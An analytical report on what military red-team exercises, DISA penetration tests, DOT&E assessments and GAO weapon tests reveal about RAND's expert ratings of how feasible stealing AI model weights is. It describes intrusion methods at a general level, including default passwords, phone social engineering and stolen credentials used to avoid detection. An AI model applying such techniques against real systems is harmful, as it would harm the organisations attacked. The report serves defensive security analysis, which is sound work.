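# What red-team exercises and penetration tests show about how feasible attacks are

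## What a feasibility rating claims and what a security test measures

In a penetration test or red-team exercise, an organisation asks skilled people to break into its computers, accounts or buildings, within agreed limits, to learn where it is weak. Armed forces, banks, election officials and software companies have commissioned them, and some of the records are public, from a US military exercise in 1997 to tests run by AI agents in 2026.

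That record is relevant to a newer concern, the theft of AI models. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Experts who advise on protecting weights have rated how likely attackers with different resources are to succeed by each route. If they judge that a small team could probably succeed by a certain route, what evidence would confirm or refute that judgement?

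Known thefts of model weights would be the natural evidence of how feasible theft is, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed, publicly documented cases as of December 2025. A few leading models have leaked, but too few to give a success rate for break-ins. The absence of known thefts does not show that theft is hard either, since a competent spy service would not announce one. Authorised attacks on other well-guarded systems are the nearest thing to an outside check on the experts' ratings. Using them this way requires knowing exactly what the experts claimed and what a given test measured.

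### The attackers, the routes and the scores

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, in 2024. The report drew its ratings from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were government security specialists, figures from the security industry, independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

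Each rating applies to an attack vector, meaning one distinct method that helps a thief get closer to the weights. There are 38 vectors in nine categories. Four run unauthorised code on the victim's machines, four abuse existing credentials (one of these is social engineering, or tricking people into giving access), four exploit flaws in the access-control system itself, and three bypass that system. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Three concern wiretaps, leaked signals and networks with no outside connection. Seven are physical, up to armed break-in and military takeover. Three go through suppliers, and five target people, for instance through bribery or extortion.

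RAND listed an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real digital system. Without such evidence, RAND still listed the vector if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts testified that secret cases exist. So most of the listed attacks are already known to be possible. The open questions are who can carry them out and how often they succeed.

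To describe who carries out an attack, RAND defined five classes of operation, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
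| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the victim |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer means | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has real access |
| OC4, standard operations of leading state-level institutions | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
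| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

These are upper limits, so an operation belongs to OC3 if it is too strong for OC2 but weaker than or comparable to the ten professionals described. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. The second gap is awkward because a great many tests by small teams fall inside it.

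Each vector then gets a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means above 80. These ranges are the scheme's most useful feature here, because a claim of "between 60 and 80 per cent" can in principle be wrong, while a claim that an attack is "feasible" is hard to refute.

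### What a score commits the experts to

The percentages mean little without the conditions attached to them, which RAND also gave to the experts during the rating.

A score describes a single operation, and the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is much higher. A vector that works one time in ten scores a 1, but ten independent attempts at ten different companies have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). RAND describes a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", which is fair for one company facing one attacker but misleading for an industry facing dozens.

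The victim is an average technology company at security level 1, or SL1. RAND defined five security levels, each meant to stop attackers at the operational capacity level with the same number, so SL1 is meant to stop amateurs. Such a company has multifactor authentication, commercial security software, a cloud provider's data centres and basic training for new staff. It has no safeguards against insiders, and it does not have to hire outside testers, which is first required at SL2. But if an attack vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts were to assume that the company has it.

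An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. For example, running code on a machine counts if it brings the attacker closer, but not if it is an employee's machine with no useful permissions. A high score is therefore not a forecast that the weights will be stolen.

The feasibility estimate combines three judgments: that the weakness exists in the target, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker would go ahead given the cost and the risk. A gang may be able to storm an office but unwilling to, and that lowers the score.

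RAND gives two answers about which attacker the score describes. The instructions to the experts refer to whichever actor in the class is most capable of the attack, while a note beneath the published scores refers to a single arbitrary actor. The instructions are probably the better guide, since the experts were given them. The choice matters most for OC3, where the most capable actor may be a disgruntled senior researcher with a valid badge. If so, a team of outsiders that fails to get into the building shows little about the rating.

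The scores describe feasibility at the time of rating. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five of the AI-specific ones.

The line between a score of 1 and a score of 2 matters most. RAND took a score above 1 as the sign that a class of attacker must be defended against, and placed the matching security measures at that level. An error of a few percentage points around 20 per cent can therefore move a costly defence from one level to the next, although RAND later adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts. The definitions of the levels give no probabilities. A system at SL2 "can likely thwart" most opportunistic professionals, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that "likely" should be a stated probability, because the paper was grading a developer on a promise of security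 "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", which is hard to hold anyone to.

### Where the scores came from

The experts first gave estimates on the five-point scale. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts debated the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were mistaken. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published figure is therefore a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, as RAND puts it, and cannot be treated as a mean with a known spread. Experts agreed much more on some groups of vectors than on others.

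RAND disregarded any expert claim that existing evidence directly contradicted. Its example is an expert who calls a vector infeasible for a class of attacker although several attackers of that class have used it. This rule is sensible, but it will mostly push scores up, because a known case can show that an attack is possible and almost nothing on the public record can show that it is not. A few known successes also do not show how often an attack succeeds. If criminal groups succeeded five times in a hundred attempts, their success rate would be 5 per cent, which is a score of 1.

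RAND saw a greater risk of underestimating what states can do. Many of the national security experts it interviewed reported that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of detected operations would be too low. The rule can therefore inflate some scores for criminals even while secrecy lowers some scores for states.

The ratings are also not wholly independent of the tests. Security professionals know what testers find, and RAND's evidence that attackers can discover weaknesses in a chosen target includes the fact that penetration tests regularly find them. When a published test agrees with a rating, part of the agreement may come from the experts' memory of similar tests, so a disagreement is more informative.

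The 2026 follow-up measured a different quantity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and extended the list to 44 vectors. Twenty experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, judged each vector on a binary scale. The researchers aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. If the conversion follows the share of experts who answered yes, a 4 would mean that most of them think the attack feasible, not that it has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success. No series of tests could check that rating in the way it could check a chance of success.

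### Kinds of test

A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in an agreed set of systems, usually with the defenders' knowledge. It produces a list of flaws to repair. A red team pursues an attacker's goal, such as reaching a particular file or control room, usually without warning the defenders, so the exercise also shows whether anyone notices. In adversary emulation, the red team copies the documented methods of a particular real attacker and does not use better methods of its own. The result is therefore evidence about how well that attacker's known methods work, and much weaker evidence about what an unrestricted team could have achieved.

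Any of these tests may start with the client giving the team an employee's login or a connection inside the network and asking how far it can get. This saves time and is realistic for insiders, but it measures only the chance of reaching the goal once an attacker has a foothold. If half of all attackers gain the foothold and 60 per cent of those reach the goal, the success rate in a test that begins inside will be 60 per cent, while the whole attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

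People use the terms "penetration testing" and "red-teaming" loosely, and RAND puts both under one heading. The tests it recommends vary widely. At SL2, an accredited outside firm reviews and tests the system. At SL3, an elite outside team gets substantial funding, the system's design and source code, employee credentials, and almost any other access it requests. One SL4 exercise starts the team on the server that holds the weights, and the team looks for ways to get data out. RAND also lists red-teaming that reasonably simulates the relevant attackers as an urgent priority for AI developers.

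All of these exercises are meant to find holes, so they measure success rates only incidentally, and poorly when the team has the source code. Estimating a rate also takes many tests. A single result is weak evidence about a score, because attempts can succeed up to 20 per cent of the time under a score of 1 and fail 20 to 40 per cent of the time under a score of 4. Ten failures in a row would be strong evidence against a score of 4, since even if the true chance of success were 60 per cent, that would happen only about once in ten thousand series. Estimating a rate near 50 per cent to within ten points either way, a range as wide as one of RAND's bands, takes roughly a hundred comparable tests at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The breach rate is the number of successful tests divided by all tests attempted, so nobody can compute it from a collection of successes alone.

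### Four things to ask of a test

An attacking team's size, time and budget place it on the OC scale, but its knowledge of the system also matters. Three consultants with the system's design documents may know more about it than a crime syndicate would learn in months. Many published tests were done by modestly resourced teams, meaning about two to ten skilled people working for days to months with public or commercial tools.

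A test's bearing on a feasibility rating depends partly on how hardened the target was. A hardened target is one whose owner has invested in protection well beyond ordinary business practice. RAND's scores assume a victim at SL1, and organisations that pay for red teams are probably above that on average, because they take security seriously enough to pay for testing. Success against a target above SL1 is therefore stronger evidence for the rating, while failure is weaker evidence against it, because the same team might have easily broken into an ordinary company.

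The rules of engagement for a test fix the time, the targets, the permitted methods and the points at which the team must stop. These limits usually make a test milder than a real attack, but a tester with a signed contract does not risk prison. The test therefore takes for granted the willingness to attack that RAND built into its scores. If real criminals avoid an attack because of the danger, testers can succeed at it far more often than its score implies without contradicting the score. No ordinary client will permit bribery, extortion or violence, so the scores for those vectors go largely untested.

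Test reports use "success" for anything from one employee clicking a link to full control of a weapon system. RAND's standard lies in between and counts a step that brings the attacker closer to the goal. End-to-end success, which means reaching the attack's final goal, is a stricter standard. An attack that needs three steps in sequence, each with a 70 per cent chance, succeeds about 34 per cent of the time. An attacker who can try three separate routes, each with a 40 per cent chance, gets through by at least one of them about 78 per cent of the time, if the chances are independent. Real campaigns both chain steps and switch routes, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly point out, so a red team's overall result can be well above or well below the score of any single vector it used.

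In an invented example, a software company at SL1 hires five consultants for six weeks. Starting from the outside, they try to copy a marked file that stands in for the weights. The test takes 30 person-weeks, compared with six for OC2's lone professional working six weeks and about 170 for OC3's ten professionals working four months. If we assume each consultant costs $5,000 a week, the test costs $150,000, which is fifteen times the OC2 ceiling and about a seventh of the OC3 ceiling. It is unclear whether RAND's budgets include wages, but $10 million for 100 people over a year would cover little besides wages, so the comparison is roughly fair. The team is too strong for OC2 and belongs in the lower part of OC3.

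If the consultants copy the file, this supports a high OC3 score for each vector they used, because the OC3 scores describe the strongest actor in that class and a much weaker one has managed the entire attack. It also supports high scores for OC4 and OC5, which have every capacity that OC3 has. It shows nothing definite about a lone attacker with $10,000. If the defenders catch the consultants in the third week, this is little evidence against high OC3 scores, because a real syndicate would have more than five times the labour and might have a friend on the staff. It is modest evidence against a high score for OC1 or OC2, since a stronger team has failed.

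If the company gives the consultants an employee's login on the first day, they resemble an insider more than a gang. Their success is then evidence of what an attacker can do with a login, not of how feasible it is to get one through social engineering or any other means.

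## Military tests of the 1990s: Eligible Receiver and the first breach rates

The US Department of Defense tested its own computers in two ways in the 1990s. In June 1997, a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, made one large surprise attack called Eligible Receiver 97. Between 1992 and 1995, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's shared networks, made about 38,000 small test attacks and counted how many worked. Eligible Receiver is much better known, and officials soon cited it as proof that a handful of people with free software could cripple the country. DISA's tests are better evidence of how often attacks succeed.

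### The exercise of June 1997

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises that tested how American commanders handled a crisis. In *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan traces the 1997 exercise to Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director. Minihan wanted senior officers to take computer attacks seriously, and had heard that the hackers always won in smaller exercises. The organisers therefore had good reason to think their demonstration would succeed.

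Getting permission took a year. The lawyers' one restriction was that the team use only commercially available equipment and software, and none of the NSA's secret tools. A declassified military briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, confirms that all the attacks used commonly available "hacker" tools. By Kaplan's account, the team then spent three and a half months studying the military's networks and choosing which computers to attack. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre put the time at three months in a speech reported in *Designing Digital Defenses* (Kozaryn, 1998).

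The exercise was "no-notice", meaning that only the people running or monitoring it knew about it, so it also tested detection. The NSA's security staff investigated the agency's lawyer for espionage because he kept coming in at odd hours.

The priority targets were the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in wartime; the Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations commands; and the Defense Logistics Agency. The after-action slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, support this list, since they include a schedule of technical briefings or assistance visits for all six organisations in the weeks after the exercise. According to the slides, work to restore systems was still under way.

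According to Kaplan, the team got into the command center on the first day, and most of the officers running its servers did not know. Many defence computers had no password, or one like "12345". Team members also searched rubbish bins for passwords. The hardest target was a server of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, which the team got into by telephoning the office, posing as technical support and asking for the password. The team only left a marker on most systems, but on some it altered messages, sent false emails, deleted files and reformatted hard drives. It also jammed some offices' fax lines. Kaplan credits only one person in the department with an effective response, a technical officer in a Marine unit who took a server offline.

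The red team may have been able to do more than it did. Its chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, said that it "only played about 30%" of what it could have (Martelle 2018, *Eligible Receiver 97*).

### Real break-ins and simulated ones

All of this happened on real but unclassified networks, Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon told reporters (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1998). The attack on electric power and emergency telephone lines, however, was "simulated, but based on assessed vulnerabilities", according to the declassified briefing. *Defense Exercises Test U.S. Ability to Deter Cyber Attack* (Ellis, 1998) reports an example given to Congress by Ellie Padgett, an official in the NSA office that supplied the team. The organisers scripted an Internet message about a fault in the 911 emergency number, on the theory that enough people would call to check the number to make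 the lines fail.

Officials nevertheless spoke of the power attack almost as if the exercise had demonstrated it. "We didn't let them take down the power system", Hamre said, "but they could have done it." *Computer hackers could disable military* (Gertz, 1998) cites unnamed officials as saying that the team could have shut down the grid within days. Bacon declined to make "apocalyptic statements about the electrical grid", though he too thought hackers could have a dramatic effect on it.

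In this phase, analysts looked at the weaknesses they knew of and judged that an attack would work, and the exercise went on as if it had. Their judgements may all have been right, but expert judgement is the same kind of evidence as a feasibility rating, so it cannot serve as an outside check on one. The electricity companies might have objected to some of the assumptions, but they took no part, according to *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015). According to Martelle, who draws on later releases, the scenario also included a ship hijacking acted out by role-players and attacks with hostages on two satellite tracking sites. These events gave the crisis staff something to respond to but did not test how hard such attacks are.

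The published accounts disagree on several details. Kaplan counts 25 attackers and Hamre 35. Kaplan and Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* say the attack took four days, but the official dates, 9 to 13 June, span five. Ellis mistakenly dates the exercise to February. The briefing's map of the simulated attack marks nine places, the "eight cities" and the Hawaiian island of Oahu. Washington is not on the map, although a popular article, *Bracing for guerrilla warfare in cyberspace*, says the simulated attack shut down emergency lines there.

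The disagreement about networks is more serious. Kaplan writes that the team penetrated the defence establishment's entire network. Security Magazine reports that it gained "root" access, meaning full administrative control, on more than 35 government networks, and *Bracing for guerrilla warfare in cyberspace* puts the number at 36 of the department's 40,000. That is about 0.1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with "entire" unless Kaplan means that the team could have entered any part of the network. The total is also doubtful, since Bacon spoke of 100,000 local networks and Kozaryn, three months later, of 10,000. We can't calculate a breach rate from these accounts anyway, because the team did not try to enter all 40,000 networks and none of the accounts says how many it did try.

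### Cheap tools and cheap attackers

Because the tools were public, officials concluded that almost anyone could have done this. Padgett told Congress that attackers could get everything they needed from the Internet and did not need a college degree. Hamre spoke of "modest know-how". They were partly right, since a good tool replaces some of its user's skill. *Information Security* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, includes a Defense Department chart in which attackers need less knowledge as their tools improve. Some scanning programs already required very little experience.

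But a tool only carries out a step, and people have to work out which of thousands of machines matter, in what order to attack them and how to avoid being noticed. The NSA team spent months on this, with no risk of prison. The agency's lawyer, Richard Marshall, told Security Magazine that the team's members were highly skilled "to a person". According to Kaplan, their everyday job was to look for weaknesses in new hardware and software designed for the Defense Department. They therefore knew the equipment and probably the habits of the people who used it. Even the telephone trick required knowing which office to call and what its technical staff might plausibly ask for.

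The price of the software matters little compared with the cost of labour. Twenty-five people working for three and a half months is about 380 person-weeks, and 35 people working for three months is about 455. At the $5,000 a week assumed earlier for a consultant, the labour would cost roughly $2 million at today's prices.

On RAND's scale of operational capacity, that is more than twice the roughly 170 person-weeks of an OC3 syndicate and about twice its budget, but less than a tenth of the labour of an OC4 operation. The team had the staff and knowledge of a state institution but could not use the secret tools and intercepted communications that make a state attacker so strong. The best estimate puts the team near the boundary between OC3 and OC4. That estimate could be wrong by a large part of a class in either direction, because the accounts disagree on the size of the team and do not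 establish that everyone worked on the attack full time. If they worked half-time, the total would be 190 to 230 person-weeks, only a little above the OC3 figure. No reading of the accounts would place the team in OC1 or OC2.

The exercise therefore supports high ratings for state attackers against targets like these and gives some support to high ratings for OC3. A real intrusion eight months later, in February 1998, provides better evidence about weaker attackers. Someone used a well-known software flaw to get into many defence computers and collect passwords, and the military feared that this was preparation for a coordinated attack. The FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California, who may have had a mentor abroad, according to *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*. Kaplan reports that the NSA team had also come across real intruders during its own attack and traced them to French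 Internet addresses.

Getting into an unclassified military computer therefore did not take an elite team. But describing both the teenagers' and the NSA team's attacks as "feasible with public tools" leaves out most of the difference between them. The teenagers did not exploit systems or data in any damaging way, while the NSA team disrupted communications at several commands within a week. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a sceptical article in Issues in Science and Technology, also acknowledged that a small team of military professionals could achieve far more than teenage hackers.

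### How often: the DISA tests

The June 1997 exercise was enough to show that a team without secret tools could enter the command center's unclassified computers. But one success gives almost no information about how often such attacks would succeed. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, it rules out only success rates below about 5 per cent, so it is consistent with every score on RAND's scale.

DISA's programme is different because its staff counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. From 1992 they tried to penetrate computers at military sites over the Internet, and GAO published the totals in May 1996.

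| Stage | Attacks | Share of the stage before | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 38,000 | | 100% |
| Gained access | about 24,700 | 65% | 65% |
| Gained access and the target noticed | 988 | 4% | 2.6% |
| Noticed and the target reported it to DISA | 267 | 27% | 0.7% |

GAO gives the 65 per cent, the 988 and the 267, and the other figures are calculated. The figures are consistent with one another, but one of GAO's conclusions does not match them. In the body of its report, GAO states that about 1 in 150 *successful* attacks drew an active response, but 267 out of 24,700 is 1 in 93. That ratio roughly fits all the attacks, successful or not (267 out of 38,000 is 1 in 142), which is how GAO describes it in the executive summary. Even this version assumes that no target reported any of the 13,300 attacks that failed.

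GAO's summary of its testimony to Congress also misstated the main result, saying that hackers "successfully penetrate DOD computer systems 65 percent of the time". The 65 per cent was the success rate of DISA's own testers. Real hackers may have been less skilled than the testers, or better at picking easy targets, and the tests cannot show which. The often-repeated estimate that the department suffered as many as 250,000 attacks in 1995 is even less reliable. Defence sites officially reported 559 attacks that year. At one report for every 142 attacks, that implies about 80,000. The figure would be higher if some reports covered several attacks, and lower if some covered none that DISA would have counted.

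DISA's 65 per cent success rate is for gaining access to one computer, and a payroll machine, for example, might not bring an attacker any closer to the goal. The rate therefore may not justify the 4 it would earn on RAND's scale if taken at face value. Its margin of error is also larger than the half a percentage point that 38,000 independent attempts would give, because one agency made all the attempts, presumably reusing its methods, and a single common flaw could account for thousands of successes. GAO also found that some installations had excellent security programmes and others did not, so the average could combine sites where attacks nearly always succeeded with sites where they rarely did.

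The DISA tests make the Eligible Receiver team's success at breaking in look unsurprising. If each attack on a computer succeeds 65 per cent of the time, an attacker who targets ten computers independently will fail on all ten only about once in 36,000 times. A well-prepared team free to choose among thousands of machines was almost certain to get into at least one. The exercise added more about how much the team could disrupt once inside and how few people would notice. Detection was also rare in the DISA tests, where the targets noticed only 4 per cent of successful break-ins.

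The Air Force's tests show how quickly a breach rate can fall. In January 1995 its Information Warfare Center attacked 1,248 computers at 15 bases and got into 46 per cent of them, gaining full administrative control of about half of those. The bases reported one attack in eight. The center's staff then helped the administrators improve their security. When they attacked the same bases again in April, they got into 12 per cent of the computers, and the bases reported one attack in four.

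If a few months of repairs can cut a breach rate by about three quarters, rates from the early 1990s cannot be applied to a technology company today. Many of the computers in Eligible Receiver lacked even a password, so they were much less secure than the average company that RAND's ratings assume, and their breach is weak evidence for a high rating now. The telephone call to the intelligence directorate may be more relevant. The directorate's server had resisted the team longer than any other, and the team got in because an employee was willing to help a caller, a weakness that a software update does not fix.

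## Two decades of Pentagon cyber testing

The Air Force's retest in April 1995 was a single experiment. In fiscal 2003, Congress made this kind of testing an annual duty of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director's office, known as DOT&E, oversees the testing of weapons under realistic conditions. According to *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of the office's annual report for 2016, the order covered every armed service and every combatant command, which is a headquarters that runs operations in one region, such as the Pacific, or of one type, such as transport. DOT&E now calls the work the Cyber Assessment Program.

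Red teams test many of the same commands year after year, so the programme provides evidence of change over two decades. There is no published breach rate, because DOT&E releases only a short unclassified chapter each year and reports most findings in words rather than numbers. The chapter has had several titles, including *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)* in 2013 and *Cyber Assessment Program* in 2021. DOT&E reports by fiscal year, so its 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025.

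### How the tests work

In the standard test, a red team plays the enemy's hackers during a command's big training exercise. It attacks the command's real network while assessors record what the attack does to the mission. DOT&E pays for the red teams, which belong to the armed services and defence agencies. The NSA certifies them, and DOT&E listed eight certified teams in 2019.

The officers in charge of an exercise seldom let a red team cause serious disruption, because the exercise lasts only a week or two and they want to use that time to train their staff. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered more realistic attacks in 2011, but DOT&E still found them rare in 2022. Stealing information has been easier to arrange, and in 2014 it was the activity that exercise leaders most often allowed, according to DOT&E. The restriction on disruption therefore weakens the evidence about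 sabotage more than the evidence about theft.

Some red teams get much more time. In 2014, three commands approved standing rules for year-round operations. In these operations, a team slowly looks for weaknesses, widens its access and then hands that access to the red team that attacks during the exercise, so the exercise does not test how hard it is to get in. DOT&E described a 2023 operation in which three red teams worked across several regions for about six months to prepare for two exercises. By 2016, these long operations had found serious flaws that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. But they need a lot of people, and in 2021 DOT&E called its operations at six commands more "part-time" than persistent.

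Short exercises and long operations imitate attackers of different strength. If a red team has five to ten people, a two-week exercise takes 10 to 20 person-weeks, a little more than the effort of RAND's lone professional (OC2) and far less than the roughly 170 person-weeks of a crime syndicate (OC3). Three such teams working for six months would put in 390 to 780 person-weeks, well above the OC3 figure, although they would spread that effort over many networks. DOT&E's yearly findings combine results from both kinds of test.

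### What the red teams met, 2013 to 2025

DOT&E reported after 12 assessments that red teams in 2013 were "consistently able to penetrate and exploit networks". Stolen passwords and unchanged default passwords were a principal way in. A year later, teams imitating beginner and intermediate attackers could still put many missions at risk, even though the networks complied with more than 85 per cent of the security standards that assessors checked. One weak password could be enough to give attackers access to a network, especially if it belonged to an administrator.

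Transportation Command was an exception. During its 2014 exercise, skilled defenders and careful users kept an intermediate-level red team from affecting the mission. The defenders used ordinary measures, such as enforcing strong passwords, hardening Internet-facing servers and reviewing network logs with scripts. DOT&E called it one of the few times a command had quickly detected and stopped such an attack.

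By 2016, some networks and weapon programmes had for the first time held off red teams that imitated attackers of limited skill. But teams working at or below what DOT&E calls the moderate level still routinely got into Pentagon networks and stayed there unnoticed for long periods.

DOT&E observed in 2017 that the successful defences occurred in small networks, such as those of command headquarters, which typically had at least one defender for every few hundred user accounts. Red teams found it easy to hide in large networks like the Air Force's, which had about 800,000 users. At one defender per 300 accounts, that network would need about 2,700 defenders.

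In 2018, DOT&E reported a growing number of cases in which red teams struggled to get in or maintain access. One of the Army's teams took part in more than 200 events that year and mostly met its objectives, but needed extra time more often than before. An analysis of the exercises from 2014 to 2017 showed that defenders were detecting red teams more often and the teams preferred stolen credentials to software flaws. Logging in as a real employee is less likely to be detected than other hacking methods.

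The 2019 findings were much worse. Critical missions remained at "high risk", and red teams with stolen credentials moved across networks and took important information "at will". DOT&E saw very few cases in which defenders quickly detected an intrusion and responded effectively. The two years' findings are consistent because red teams were taking longer to get in but still usually succeeded, and they met little resistance once inside.

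In 2021, after 45 assessments, DOT&E wrote that red teams had difficulty degrading missions where well-trained staff actively defended a network built on "zero trust" ideas. Such a network keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside. In 2022, at least two commands had headquarters networks that red teams could not penetrate, or could not move around in when they had access. But DOT&E also wrote that its teams "routinely breach network perimeters", so those headquarters were probably much better defended than average.

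In 2023 the outer defences were effective at most of the commands and services assessed, and defenders stopped more attacks before the red team reached its goal. Red teams that got inside were "generally successful". DOT&E still thought a persistent attacker was highly likely to get through any perimeter eventually.

The 2025 chapter reports the same trend, with red teams finding it harder to gain and keep access. DOT&E supported more than 70 events that year, but that figure is not a count of attacks.

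| Type of event in 2025 | Number | Attack on the Pentagon's own defences? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments during exercises | 16 | Yes |
| Physical security tests | 9 | Yes |
| Long-stay campaigns | 6 | Yes |
| Cooperative tests and tabletop exercises | 12 | Some, with the defenders' cooperation |
| Tests of US capabilities such as cyber attack and jamming | 12 | No |
| Special projects | 17 | Some |

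Only 31 of the 72 events are clearly attacks on the department's own defences. The nine physical tests found weaknesses at several sites that would let an intruder then attack the networks. In the long-stay campaigns, red teams used their access at one command to prepare attacks on others, so a weaker headquarters can expose a well-defended one that trusts it.

These tests have largely not covered the commercial clouds that hold classified military data. From 2021 to 2023, DOT&E complained each year that it could not test them independently, at first because the contracts did not allow it. RAND's average technology company also keeps its systems in a cloud provider's data centres, and the programme has produced little public evidence on how well such centres withstand a red team.

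### Weapons under development

The best public account of how weapons fared in similar tests is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by Congress's auditor, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO read security test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected major weapon systems. It also interviewed officials from nine weapon programmes, chosen to cover every service and several kinds of weapon. The nine were not a random sample, so their answers cannot be generalised to all programmes. GAO withheld the names of the weapons and did not identify the test reports.

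GAO's main finding was that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws an enemy could use to endanger a mission. Testers with fairly simple tools took full or partial control of systems and mostly went unnoticed.

In the best-known case, a two-person team got into a weapon system in one hour and took full control of it in one day. That is less labour than the several days RAND allows even an amateur. But the two were professional testers, and GAO does not say what they knew about the system or where they started. Officials from one programme complained that testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that the extra help made up for the greater time and money real enemies have. That reply is reasonable if the test is meant to imitate a state, but much less convincing for a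 small criminal group, which may never obtain the design documents. The case therefore only weakly supports a high rating for OC1 or OC2.

The weapons tested were also easier targets than their price, which can reach billions of dollars, suggests. Until around 2014 the Pentagon paid little attention to the computer security of weapons, and many programmes began without any high-level security requirement. Some testers got in by looking up a default password on the Internet.

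Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined attacker can keep trying for months, so it hardly matters whether guessing a password takes hours or days. GAO kept the example anyway because it showed how easily the team got in.

One system kept out remote users but not insiders or "near-siders". Near-siders have no right to use a system but can physically reach part of it, such as a visitor touring a ship. Against this system, the outsiders in RAND's OC3 class might deserve a low score and the insiders a high one, and a single score would not show that difference.

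Defenders often missed attacks that their equipment had recorded. One team worked for several weeks without detection, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". A third team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. In another test, an intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red.

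Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers generally imitated attackers of low or moderate skill and left out whole categories of attack, such as counterfeit parts. In one case they could not test the contractor's corporate network, which the weapon relied on. A stronger attacker would probably have found more flaws. But these weapons were still in development, and the manufacturers may have fixed some of the flaws before delivery.

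### Better defences or weaker red teams?

If red teams find networks harder to enter, the defenders may have improved or the red teams may have declined, and DOT&E has published evidence for both.

The Pentagon's red teams have long been losing their best people. In 2016, DOT&E wrote that the Pentagon had an enviable share of master-level operators seven years earlier, but that many had since left for better-paid private jobs. Demand for red teams more than doubled over the same period. More operators left in 2018, and by 2019 the skills of several certified teams had declined so far that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively, and no team could routinely imitate an advanced state attacker. After further losses, DOT&E expected in 2023 that replacing the operators who had left would take many years. Overwork also makes the teams less effective. When they became slower in 2018, DOT&E attributed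 this partly to better defences and partly to too little time to prepare.

DOT&E stands to gain from complaining about staffing, since it usually asks for more money when it does. Still, its admission that some of its certified attackers are no longer usable is believable because it is embarrassing for a test office.

A general loss of skill among the red teams, however, would have made every network harder to attack, and not every network became harder. In 2017 the red teams did badly against small, well-staffed networks but moved freely in large ones. In 2023 they had trouble at the perimeter and much less behind it. Weaker attackers could produce this pattern only if the weakest teams happened to get the best-defended targets, and nothing in the public chapters suggests that they did. The red teams also attributed their difficulties in 2017 to defenders having installed software updates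 and configured their systems better. Rising detection is more ambiguous evidence of better defense, because less skilled teams are also easier to catch.

Headquarters networks probably did become harder for attackers of low and moderate skill to break into, and the red teams' decline probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. For the ratings, the improvement is a reason to doubt that a small team would succeed quickly against a well-defended network. It is very weak evidence about OC5 attackers and weak evidence about OC4 attackers, because the programme has seldom been able to imitate attackers of that strength. DOT&E judged in 2018 that defences were not improving faster than likely enemies' abilities.

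The test office has since lost most of its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) summarises a June 2026 GAO review of cuts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. It also dropped 90 of the 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list, some because they had ended or merged with others. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

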